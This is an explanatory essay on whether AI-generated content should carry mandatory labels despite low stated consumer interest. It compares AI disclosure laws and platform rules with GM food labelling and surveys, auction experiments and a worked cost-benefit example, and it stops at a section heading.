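# Should AI content be labelled if consumers say they do not care? Evidence from food labelling

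## What AI and food disclosure rules require

A disclosure mandate requires sellers or publishers to show the public a stated fact about a product. Governments write most of these rules, and online platforms write others for the people who sell or post there. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, China, India and some US states adopted mandates for AI-generated content. Older mandates cover genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from organisms altered by genetic engineering. Critics of both kinds of mandate object that many people tell survey researchers the information would make no difference to them. If this stated interest is low, the case for requiring disclosure looks weak.

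The country song "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's US chart of country song downloads in November 2025. Its singer, Breaking Rust, does not exist, and generative AI produced the whole album, according to Reason's *A Hit Country Song Made by AI* (2026). If the song came out today, EU law would probably oblige whoever released it commercially to disclose the use of AI. Chinese law would also require a notice, and Apple Music would expect the record label or distributor to tag the track. These duties would apply even if listeners said they did not care how the song was made.

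The listener could hardly have worked out the origin alone. In a study by the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos, reported by DW, 97% of respondents could not tell fully AI-generated tracks from human-made ones. Longer exposure does not seem to help much. The band Velvet Sundown drew a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before it revealed that it was synthetic. Economists call such a feature a credence attribute, meaning that buyers cannot check it before or after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in 1973, building on Phillip Nelson's distinction between qualities that shoppers can inspect before paying, such as the colour of a shirt, and those they discover in use, such as the taste of tinned fish.

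GM origin is also a credence attribute, since nobody can taste it in a tortilla. But a laboratory can find altered DNA in raw maize, Deezer runs software that flags AI tracks, and producers usually know whether they used GM ingredients or AI. A mandate passes this information on to buyers.

A label that reports origin is a process label, which describes how a product was made rather than its properties or effects. The compulsory labels shoppers know best describe the product itself. A safety warning, such as an allergen notice, names a hazard and implies an action, while a nutrition panel lists amounts of sugar, salt or fat that a laboratory can check. Two physically identical products can carry different process labels. Refined sugar from GM beet is the same sucrose as refined sugar from conventional beet, and in principle the same sound file could come from a singer or an AI generator.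 Anyone defending a process label therefore has to explain why a product's history matters apart from its contents.

Some AI labels are closer to warnings. Viewers who see a label on a fabricated video of a politician's speech learn that the speech never took place, as well as how the video was made. GM labels have no real equivalent, so food labelling is a better comparison for labels on AI-generated songs than for labels on fabricated speeches.

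### AI rules in force in December 2026

The most detailed rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, took effect a few days earlier. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 50's start date.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market, as the maker of a music generator does. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the content as artificial. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority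 in professional work: a newspaper, say, or an advertising agency. Deployers have to disclose deepfakes to the people who see or hear them, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. (They must separately notify anyone on whom they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which is a privacy matter.)

A deployer must still disclose AI content even if the provider has embedded a hidden mark in it. People must be able to perceive the notice without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content, according to the European Commission's official answers in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

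The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a realistic invented person qualifies but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. A lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff is a deepfake even if nobody means to deceive, but an advertisement showing mice arguing about cheese is not. An AI image needs a label if it makes a product look better than it is, while an image of a real car in front of a generated landscape normally doesn't.

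The exceptions remove a good deal of everyday AI use:

- **Private use.** Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Someone who regularly earns money from such content is.
- **Standard editing.** Providers need not mark the results of spell-checking, noise reduction, small colour corrections or translation. They do have to mark an AI-generated summary, because it goes beyond tidying up what a person wrote.
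- **Edited text.** A publisher can leave AI-generated text on public matters unlabelled if a person with relevant knowledge has examined its substance, or an editor has exercised real control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility. Checking the grammar is not enough.
- **Art.** For evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, deployers need only disclose the deepfake in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work.
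- **Law enforcement.** Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt.

The relevant exception for songs is the one for art. The guidelines list AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists as a creative deepfake, and a convincing invented singer seems likely to count as one too. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* (2026) takes the lighter duty to mean something like a credit rather than a mark across the whole track. It also counts streaming services as deployers, which looks too broad under the Commission's definition, since a service that only hosts a song has not used the AI system that generated it. On that reading, the duty would fall on the artist or the record label.

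Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. This grace period, which has now ended, did not cover visible labels. Content that people generated before 2 August needs no label, so the rules do not apply to "Walk My Walk". National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Firms that want a recognised way to comply can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which comes with an optional EU icon.

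The Commission says the deepfake label is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. That purpose does not depend on whether audiences like AI-generated work.

China's rules extend further, to ordinary users who post AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and enforcement began on 1 September that year, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Services must attach both a visible label and a hidden one. An image might carry the words "AI-generated" and an audio file a rhythmic cue, while the file's metadata records the type of content, the name or code of the service provider and a content number, according to Linklaters' *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*. Users who publish synthetic content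 must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures forbid tampering with labels and have no lighter requirements for art. A service may provide a file without the visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it.

India places most of the responsibility on platforms. Its government amended its internet rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, to cover "synthetically generated information" in audio, visual and audio-visual form, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). The definition excludes plain text. Services that let people create or share such content must ensure it carries a prominent label and, where technically possible,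 permanent metadata, according to Open's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes*. The largest social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical means to check the answers.

New York's law is much narrower. Since 9 June 2026, advertisers have had to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in their advertisements, meaning a digitally created figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) notes that the presence of such a figure triggers the duty, even if the advertisement misleads no one. This makes the requirement the purest process label among the AI laws. The law does not prescribe the notice's wording or form. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"* lists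 exemptions for audio-only advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and promotions for films, games and other expressive works that use the performer in the same way. The New York State Senate's *S8420A* (2025) sets small penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires companies that run AI generators to include a hidden disclosure in the image, video and audio files their users create. They must also offer users the option of adding a clear, lasting notice, and supply a public detection tool. The Act applies to generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users, and its first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The Act does not cover text, and lawmakers were already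 considering changes when it took effect, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to detect provenance data in the content they distribute. The law will cover makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later.

A wholly AI-generated song with an invented singer, released in December 2026, would therefore reach its listeners in quite different states:

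| Rule | In force since | Who has the duty | What the listener gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Maker of the generator (hidden mark); artist or record label (notice) | Probably a credit or similar unobtrusive notice |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Generator, platform and uploader | A spoken or rhythmic cue, or a notice in the player |
| India's amended internet rules | 20 February 2026 | Platforms and generation tools | A prominent label, if the voice passes for a real person's |
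| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | Advertisers | Nothing, because the song is not an advertisement |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Generators with over one million monthly users | Nothing, unless whoever generated the song opted for a visible notice |

### Platform rules

Some platforms acted before legislators did. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, has required developers to declare AI-generated content since January 2024 and publishes the declaration on the game's store page. In January 2026 it revised the form to exclude tools that only make development more efficient and to focus on the art, sound and writing that players encounter. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic video since March 2024, with exemptions for animation, obvious special effects and help with scripts. Music Business Worldwide reported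 that YouTube now labels photorealistic AI video even when the creator does not disclose it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they have created or altered digitally, and adds its own notice when it detects industry-standard marks in a file.

Music services differ in whether they label AI content and who decides what gets labelled. Apple Music requires record labels and distributors to tag artwork, recordings, compositions and videos when AI generates a "material portion" of them, according to the trade blog AI Musicpreneur. Deezer detects and tags AI tracks itself, and Amazon Music does not flag them. Spotify at first showed AI credits only where artists volunteered them. Since mid-September 2026 it has also applied an "AI Persona" badge on its own judgment, and by default it keeps badged profiles out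 of its recommendations. The commentator Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, objected that an informational label had become a means of deciding who gets an audience, which is a fair description of the rule.

### Rules for genetically modified food

Vermont's GM labelling law was the first to take effect in a US state, and it lasted four weeks. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would start only once enough neighbouring states joined in. Vermont's Act 120, which Governor Peter Shumlin signed in May 2014, had no such condition and came into force on 1 July 2016. It required makers of packaged food to print the words "produced with genetic engineering", or a variant for products that were partly or possibly GM, and set fines of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Restaurant meals, alcohol, and meat and milk from animals that had eaten GM feed were exempt.

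On 29 July 2016 President Obama signed the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Law, which barred states from keeping their own GM labelling rules and told the US Department of Agriculture to write a national one. The department published its rule in December 2018, and compliance became mandatory on 1 January 2022. The rule used the word "bioengineered" instead of more familiar terms, and let companies disclose through printed text, a symbol, a digital link such as a QR code, or a text-message service. It exempted restaurants and very small manufacturers, and allowed up to 5% unintended GM material in each ingredient. It also excluded food in which the altered genetic material is no longer detectable, such as many refined oils and sugars. Opponents challenged both the exclusion of refined foods and the use of QR codes in court. Congress gave the department no power to fine companies or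 order recalls, so it enforces the rule by auditing companies and publishing the results.

The EU's first compulsory GM labelling rules date from the late 1990s, and the present system, under Regulations 1829/2003 and 1830/2003, has applied since April 2004. Food produced from a GM organism needs a label even if no altered DNA or protein remains in it. Accidental traces of an authorised GM crop are exempt up to 0.9% of each ingredient, compared with 5% in the United States. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed are also exempt, as they were under Vermont's law.

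A bottle of refined oil from GM soybeans therefore needs a label in France, but under the department's 2018 rule it could go without one in Ohio. The EU's is a process label, which depends entirely on how the oil was made, while the American rule depends partly on what remains in the oil. Because no test of the finished oil can show whether it came from GM soybeans, the EU requires each business in the supply chain to inform the next one in writing and keep the records for five years. The hidden marks that the EU, China and California now require in AI-generated files likewise record the origin of content when people cannot tell it by looking or listening.

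## What consumers mean when they say they do not care

Researchers have measured stated interest in GM and AI labels in at least four ways. Some ask an open question and count how many people mention the subject. Some name the subject and ask how important it is, or whether the law should require a label. Others ask whether learning that a product involves GM or AI would change people's opinion of it, and a few find out whether people look at the label at all. The results differ so much that campaigners for and against labels can both cite accurate figures.

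### Opinion on GM labels

Hallman, Cuite and Morin (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Labeling Genetically Modified Foods*, asked one national sample of Americans about labelling in several ways. Before mentioning GM food, they asked what people would like to see on food labels that was not already there. Only 7% brought up GM ingredients, about as many as wanted to know where the food was grown or processed. When asked to rate the importance of GM information on a label, 59% called it very or extremely important. When asked directly whether the law should require GM labels, 73% said yes.

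The 59% for GM ingredients looks less impressive beside the other ratings in Rutgers University's *Most Americans Pay Little Attention to Genetically Modified Foods, Survey Says*. Hormones scored 63%, pesticides 62%, antibiotics 61% and American origin 60%. Allergens, which can put a shopper in hospital, also scored 59%. Respondents seem to have rated nearly everything on the list as important.

But the 7% is misleading too, because people rarely ask for a label on something they have never noticed. Only 43% of the sample knew that shops sold GM food, and only 26% thought they had ever eaten any, although GM varieties made up at least 90% of the maize, soybeans and sugar beet grown in the US. Only about a quarter knew that the law did not require GM labels. So the open question mostly counted people who already followed the debate. In the same survey, 63% said they would be upset if a restaurant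 served them GM food without their knowledge, which suggests that the public was not indifferent.

McFadden and Lusk (2016), in *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, gave critics of labelling their best-known statistic. They surveyed 1,004 Americans in September 2015 and found that 84% supported mandatory labels on food with GM ingredients, while 80% supported them on food containing DNA, which would cover most groceries.

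Ignorance is part of the explanation, since 32% of the sample thought vegetables had no DNA. But even if everyone who made this mistake wanted DNA labels, nearly half the sample must have wanted them without making it. McFadden and Lusk suggest that people replace a hard question about policy with an easy one, something like whether they would accept free information on a subject they know little about, which hardly anyone turns down. Accepting free information is weak evidence that people want a label, but it is no evidence that they are indifferent. The same caution applies to polls on AI labels, and a pollster could test whether people are answering the easier question by also asking about labels on content made with "editing software".

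Ballots come closer to a question with a cost attached. A New York Times poll in 2013 found 93% of Americans in favour of GM labels, according to the University of Vermont, yet voters in four states rejected them:

- **California, 2012.** More than 60% of likely voters had supported Proposition 37 in early polls, as Baertlein and Gillam (2012), in *California seen rejecting push to label genetically altered food*, reported. It lost by 51.4% to 48.6%, according to the ballot record *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012).
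- **Washington, 2013.** The early count showed 46% in favour, and the final result was closer, at about 49%.
- **Colorado, 2014.** The measure lost by two to one after Monsanto and DuPont Pioneer, which sell GM seed, gave more than $16 million to the campaign against it, according to National Geographic (2014).
- **Oregon, 2014.** The measure lost by fewer than a thousand votes after a recount.

Supporters of labelling blame campaign spending. Opponents say that support in the polls was shallow and fell once people heard about costs. Both can be right, since advertising changes weak preferences more easily than strong ones. In California, support had fallen before the vote, and the proposition had trailed in polls for weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election aftermath* (2012). People could also want the information but dislike the bill. Proposition 37 would have banned companies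 from marketing GM food, and some other processed food, as "natural", and regulating it could have cost the state a million dollars or more a year. Still, close to half of voters in three of the four states chose a particular law after hearing a well-funded case against it, a share far from both 93% and 7%.

Fewer people feel strongly about GM food than any of these votes suggests. According to the Extension Foundation's *Navigating the Grocery Store Aisle*, 16% of Americans in 2016 and 22% in 2018 said they cared deeply about it.

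### Opinion on AI labels

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

Pew also described seven situations in which someone learns of AI's involvement, in most cases after a good experience. The results appear in Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*:

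| What AI made or did | View would not change | View would get worse |
|---|---|---|
| A song they really liked | 58% | 38% |
| A helpful customer service chat | 53% | 41% |
| A painting they really liked | 48% | 49% |
| A treatment their doctor suggested | 41% | 45% |
| A news article they learned from | 36% | 56% |
| The decision on their loan application | 35% | 57% |
| A local candidate's speech they liked | 25% | 71% |

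The top row alone does not show that consumers do not care. If 76% of people think it important to recognise AI content and 58% would like an AI song just as much, at least a third must hold both views. The song question asked only whether learning that AI made a song they already liked would change how much they liked it. A listener can go on enjoying a song and still want to know whether a person wrote it, perhaps because they would rather their subscription money went to musicians. Pew's importance question also left out music, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

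In its published results, the closest Pew Research Center (2025) comes to an open question about labels is asking 1,515 people who had rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words. Some 11% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is real, and twice as many said that AI makes people dependent or lazy. As with GM food, few people raise the subject unprompted, even in a group that is already worried.

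When asked directly, people are as enthusiastic about AI labels as they are about GM labels. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, in which 71% favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified, and 6% opposed it. *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026), by the entertainment data company Luminate, brings together three other polls. In these, 93% of US consumers thought companies should tell viewers about AI in films and television, 97% of US gamers wanted some disclosure from game developers, and 73% of music streaming users wanted to know when a service recommended fully AI-generated songs.

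People differed in how much disclosure they wanted. The 93% who wanted it for film and television included 21% of respondents who wanted it only if AI had played a major part. Among the gamers, 49% wanted a full account of where developers had used AI, 31% would settle for a general statement and 17% wanted to hear only about major features. The share who said they did not want to know was largest for music, at 22%.

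Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) finds that consumers are more wary of AI-assisted media than interested in it, and that young people disagree most sharply with one another. About a third of Luminate's respondents feel indifferent to AI music, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. Net sentiment (positive minus negative) fell from −13 to −20 points between May and November 2025, mostly because people who had been positive turned negative. Luminate did not ask them why, but its analyst Audrey Schomer suspects that musicians' campaigns against AI and worries about jobs had some influence. Attitudes were still changing in 2025, so the public's indifference to AI music early that year was not settled enough to base a law on.

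Video games offer a rare chance to ask people who already see AI notices when they shop, because Valve requires the notices on Steam's store pages. Simon Carless, founder of the analysis firm GameDiscoverCo, surveyed about 3,800 Steam users in the summer of 2026. In *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, he reports that 43% had no real problem with buying a game that carried an AI notice, 26% were neutral and 31% had a negative view. Only 8% said they would refuse to buy. Of the respondents, 44% said they read the notice in detail, 45% glanced at it and 11% ignored it.

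Carless cautions that his respondents, whom he recruited through prize giveaways, are more committed than the typical Steam player. The 44% is probably too high for Steam as a whole, because committed players probably read store pages more closely and people tend to overstate how much they read. The direction of any bias in the 43% is harder to guess, since committed players could be either more hostile to AI or more used to it.

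About 56% of the players Carless surveyed thought developers should disclose their use of AI programming tools, which Valve's form no longer covers, while 8% thought they should not. Yet coding was by far the most common answer when he asked which uses of AI players accepted. Many players apparently want to know even about uses they don't mind, so asking people whether a fact would put them off is a poor way to find out whether they want to know it.

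### Whether shoppers do not care or do not read

By the early 2000s, European food companies had noticed that GM and conventional versions of their products sold about equally well, although 80% to 90% of Europeans told pollsters they did not want GM food. The economists Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux tested two explanations, that shoppers did not really care or that they had not seen the label. They ran their experiments in Grenoble with real money, and with ordinary residents instead of the usual students.

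The study used a Vickrey auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the item is worth to you risks losing it at a price you would have paid, and bidding more risks overpaying, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what you think it is worth. This makes the bids a better guide to people's preferences than their answers to a pollster.

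*Europeans can't tell modified food by their labels, study finds* (Purdue News, 2002) describes the first experiment, in which each participant received 150 francs, then worth about $21, and bid on large chocolate bars. The ingredient list on one kind mentioned GM content. Participants spent three minutes alone with the packaging and nothing else to look at, but most did not notice the mention. They bid less than 2% below the price of the conventional bar for it. Once the economists told them about the GM ingredients, most were still willing to buy, but only at about a third off.

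Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2001), in *Do Consumers Not Care about Biotech Foods*, concluded that GM labels had not hurt demand largely because customers did not notice them. Steady sales of a labelled product are therefore weak evidence of whether buyers care. The size of the discount in the experiment should be treated with some caution, because an experimenter who announces a fact also signals that it matters, which a supermarket shelf does not do. The finding that people miss the label is more secure, since shoppers spend far less time on each package than the three minutes allowed in the experiment. European courts nevertheless assume that consumers read the ingredient list before buying, and de Jager and Dijkstra (2025) tested that assumption in a supermarket in *What's in it for Consumers*.

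People browsing AI content online may have even less time. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) gave participants four seconds to view each labelled face, and suggests that people scrolling through a feed spend less. It also argues that the position of a notice determines where viewers direct their attention. If a platform puts an AI credit behind a menu, as many music apps do with songwriting credits, and few listeners open it, that will not show that they do not care.

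The second experiment measured how much people cared once they knew a food was genetically modified. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) found in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?* that about 35% of a representative sample of French consumers refused to buy the GM product, 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% were indifferent or preferred it. The 42% cut their bids by 26.5% on average, according to Ruffieux's *Consumer Behaviours When Confronted with GMOs in Food* (2005).

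When the same researchers asked people about their intentions, 92% said they would refuse GM chips or tomatoes, so the polls overstated refusal by a factor of more than two and a half. Still, the public's objections were not just talk, since more than three-quarters of participants either refused the GM product or lowered their bids for it. Those who refused had often placed little value on the conventional product, so they gave up little. Telling participants more about GM crops and why they are grown barely changed their bids, which suggests that they were not simply misinformed.

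These experiments took place in France around the height of the European dispute over GM food. American shoppers would probably have reacted less strongly, and the sales data from Vermont's brief labelling mandate are a better guide to their behaviour. The distinction between not caring and not noticing applies in both countries.

### Five meanings of "I don't care"

A person who tells a pollster that a label would make no difference may say so for any of five reasons, only one of which is the kind of indifference that critics of mandatory labelling need for their argument.

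The simplest case is informed indifference, where a person knows the fact, has considered it and does not mind. The best example is the 23% in Grenoble who bid as much or more for food after learning it was GM, because they could have lowered their bids. Steam players who see an AI notice on a store page and buy the game anyway are also in this group. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* gives a more detailed breakdown of Carless's figures, in which 23% of players had "absolutely no problem" with AI in games and another 20% were fine with it. These people have little use for a label and have reason to resent paying for it.

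Others don't know that the question affects them. Only about a quarter of Americans in 2013 believed they had eaten GM food, so labelling it may have seemed irrelevant to many of the rest. The gap in knowledge is narrower with AI. By June 2025, 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about it, according to Pew Research Center, but people usually don't know when AI made the song they are hearing. Velvet Sundown's million monthly listeners had no occasion to decide whether they cared until the band's origin came out. Surveys about hypothetical songs can't reproduce that discovery very well, and polls taken before people know they are affected tend to understate how many will mind.

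Some people trust someone else to check. When McFadden and Lusk asked how the country should decide on mandatory GM labels, 58% of respondents chose the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most food in the United States, and only 8% chose a ballot. Shoppers who trust regulators to keep dangerous food off the shelf may ignore labels for that reason. News readers may likewise assume that an editor has checked the copy. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 33% of people across six countries think journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it.

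This kind of indifference is reasonable only if the check that consumers rely on takes place. The EU's labelling exemption for AI text that an editor has reviewed makes sense for readers who rely on editors, but if a publisher skips the review, readers who said they did not need a label have lost their reason for not needing one.

Another group is already served by other labels. A shopper who avoids GM ingredients can buy organic food, whose rules forbid them, or look for an absence label, a voluntary claim such as "non-GMO" about what a producer did not use. Such a shopper has little reason to ask for another label, and Hallman and colleagues' open question covered only information that was not already on the label. The French experiments support this indirectly. About a third of participants raised their bids, by 28% on average, for a product guaranteed GM-free. Adding that the same product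 was organic made no significant difference, although an organic label does raise the value of ordinary food. Part of what people buy with an organic label seems to be the absence of GM ingredients.

Music listeners have fewer substitutes for a mandatory label. They can stick to artists they know, or switch to Deezer for its AI tags. It is unclear how many people say they don't care because they already have such substitutes, since few surveys include a question about this. These people do want the information, so their answers count against a mandate only while the voluntary labels remain available and honest.

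Finally, some people care on behalf of others. They expect to be fine themselves but worry about more gullible people, or about musicians losing income, so they can truthfully say that AI would not change their view of a song and still support a labelling law. Noussair offered a related explanation for the French paradox, telling Purdue News that people answer opinion polls as voters and shop as consumers. The Reuters Institute found a similar split in the six countries it surveyed. Optimists about AI's effect on their own lives outnumbered pessimists in four, but pessimists about its effect on society significantly outnumbered optimists in three.

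Psychologists call the belief that media influence other people more than oneself the third-person effect. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland and found that they expected deepfakes to influence others more than themselves. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations, just under the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. People who saw a bigger effect on others were more likely to support regulation, but the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people saw themselves as easily influenced too. Concern for others therefore probably explains only a small part of the support for AI labels.

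### Where the claim holds

The claim that consumers do not care is closest to the truth for recorded music. Most Americans say that AI's involvement would not change their opinion of a song they like, and about a third have no feelings about AI music either way. But nearly three-quarters of streaming users want AI recommendations identified, so the claim describes listeners' reactions to a song better than their wish to know about AI's involvement. The claim is also much less true of younger listeners. Pew Research Center found that 53% of adults under 30 would like a song less if AI was involved, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over.

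Opinion on games is similar, with a larger tolerant group and a firm minority who would refuse to buy. Opinion on paintings splits almost evenly. Young adults are again more hostile, and 66% of them say they would like a painting less if AI made it.

The claim that consumers do not care whether content is made by AI is mostly false for news. A majority of Americans would lose confidence in what they had learned from an article if AI had written it. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. Attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used, though, and 55% accept it for correcting spelling and grammar, so few readers are likely to want a label for that.

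The claim that people do not care does not hold in politics, where seven in ten would think less of a candidate who had used AI to write a speech. Medicine is not a content market, but people care about AI use there too. In June 2026, 72% of US adults thought it extremely or very important for a healthcare provider to tell them about its use of AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say it's highly important that their healthcare provider tells them*.

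Indifference to GM food is harder to judge because it depends on the country and on whether anyone has drawn shoppers' attention to the label. In France, perhaps a quarter of consumers were indifferent once they were made aware of it. In the United States, a minority cares a great deal, a larger group supports labelling if it costs nothing, and most people seldom think about it.

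## When a label is worth its cost although most people ignore it

Most Americans told Pew that AI's involvement would not change how much they liked a song, but an economist assessing a labelling rule would pay more attention to the rest. Information is valuable to a buyer when it leads to a better decision. By this measure, a label benefits only listeners who would skip the song if they knew about the AI, and each gains the difference in value between that song and what they play instead. The total benefit therefore depends on how many people would choose differently and how much each would gain.

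The average value people place on human authorship doesn't show whether a label would be useful. Suppose that AI-written and human-written novels are equally entertaining, and that the human ones cost 50 cents more. If every reader valued human authorship at 30 cents, nobody would pay the extra and a label would change nothing. If one reader in ten valued it at $3 and the rest at nothing, the average would still be 30 cents, but a label would let that tenth of readers gain $2.50 each by choosing human-written novels. The label would be useful in the second case even though 90% of readers are indifferent.

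### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula turns this reasoning into cents per sale. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Net value per sale = q·p·(s·L − m·H) − c

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of buyers who notice the label | 50% |
| p | Share of items made with AI | 40% |
| s | Share of buyers who would be better off switching away from an AI item | 10% |
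| L | What each of them gains by switching | $3 |
| m | Share of buyers who would switch because of a false belief | 5% |
| H | What each of those buyers loses | $1 |
| c | Cost of the rule, spread over all sales | $0.01 |

Buyers who cannot tell the items apart pick an AI one 40% of the time, and half of those who do notice its label, so the label can affect 20% of sales. Among the buyers who notice it, one in ten gains $3 and one in twenty loses $1, for an average gain of 25 cents. Spread over all sales, that is 5 cents per sale. Subtracting the label's cost of 1 cent leaves a net gain of 4 cents per sale, even though 85% of buyers who read the label would do nothing differently.

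How few people could care before the rule stopped paying? Setting the net value to zero and solving for s gives about 3.3%. The rule would cover its cost even if some 97% of buyers had nothing to gain from it. (That 97% includes the 5% whom the label misleads. If it misled nobody, the break-even share would be about 1.7%.)

Real minorities can be larger than that. Of the Steam players Carless surveyed, 8% said they would refuse to buy a game with an AI notice, and about 35% of the French participants in the Grenoble auctions refused GM food once they knew what it was. Neither figure measures how much those people would gain by avoiding the product, so neither proves that a label would be worth its cost. But it could be, even if a poll shows that most people are indifferent.

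The example is more sensitive to how many buyers notice the label. If only 10% notice it and everything else stays the same, the gain disappears. Most of the Grenoble participants overlooked the GM ingredient on the packaging, so if a rule allows the notice to appear in small print, the share of buyers who see it could easily fall below 10%.

Existing absence labels matter even more. Suppose that 90% of the people who would benefit from a compulsory label already buy items certified as human-made. The label can then help only the rest, who are 1% of all buyers, while it still misleads 5% and costs a cent. Its net value falls to −$0.014 per sale. Some of the misled buyers would presumably use the certificate too, and if 90% of them did, the loss would shrink to half a cent. If only people with good reasons to switch used the certificate, the mandate would have no net benefit once two-thirds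 of them did so.

Something like this may have happened with GM food. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) found that Vermont's compulsory label had no measurable additional effect on demand for ready-to-eat cereals, many of which already carried a voluntary non-GMO label.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that buyers who want to switch can find an equally good unlabelled alternative at the same price. If the human-made item costs $1 more, the people with good reason to switch gain $2 instead of $3, the mistaken ones lose $2 instead of $1, and the net value falls from 4 cents to 1 cent. If no alternative exists, buyers can only use the label to decide whether to buy or go without. The formula is also unreliable at high values of p. It implies that a label becomes more useful as AI spreads, but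 once nearly everything carries the label, buyers have few alternatives and learn less from it.

The formula assumes that labels don't affect people who keep buying. This may overstate the benefit of labels, because some of these people may enjoy the item less after reading the label. In the example, an average loss of about 24 cents for each buyer who reads the label and buys anyway would cancel the gain. Sunstein (2021), in *Are food labels good?*, points out that people often prefer not to know something and that their preferences can change, which makes it hard to say whether a label has left them better off. For example, a calculation that assumes fixed tastes can't easily account for a listener who comes to dislike AI music because labels keep drawing attention to it.

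The formula also leaves out some benefits of a label. It assigns no value to satisfying the curiosity of people who want to know how a song was made but would play it regardless, and it excludes benefits to anyone other than the buyer, such as a musician who gains a listener.

Finally, the formula assumes that sellers obey the rule and keep making the same things. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, drop both assumptions in a mathematical model of a content platform. Creators decide whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Viewers rate labelled content lower, and they rate a creator lower still if the platform catches undisclosed AI use, which it does only some of the time. The paper compares a platform that relies on its own detection with one that also requires creators to disclose.

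Compulsory disclosure benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. When AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI and does not improve what viewers see. When it is very good, viewers' distrust of the label and the cost of enforcement discourage creators from using a tool that would improve their work. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to partial screening and then to no enforcement.

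In the model, compulsory disclosure leaves creators as a group worse off even where the platform gains. Rules are compared by the platform's profit, so the model doesn't settle what a government should do, but a calculation that covers only buyers would miss the loss to creators.

### Demand that comes from a mistake

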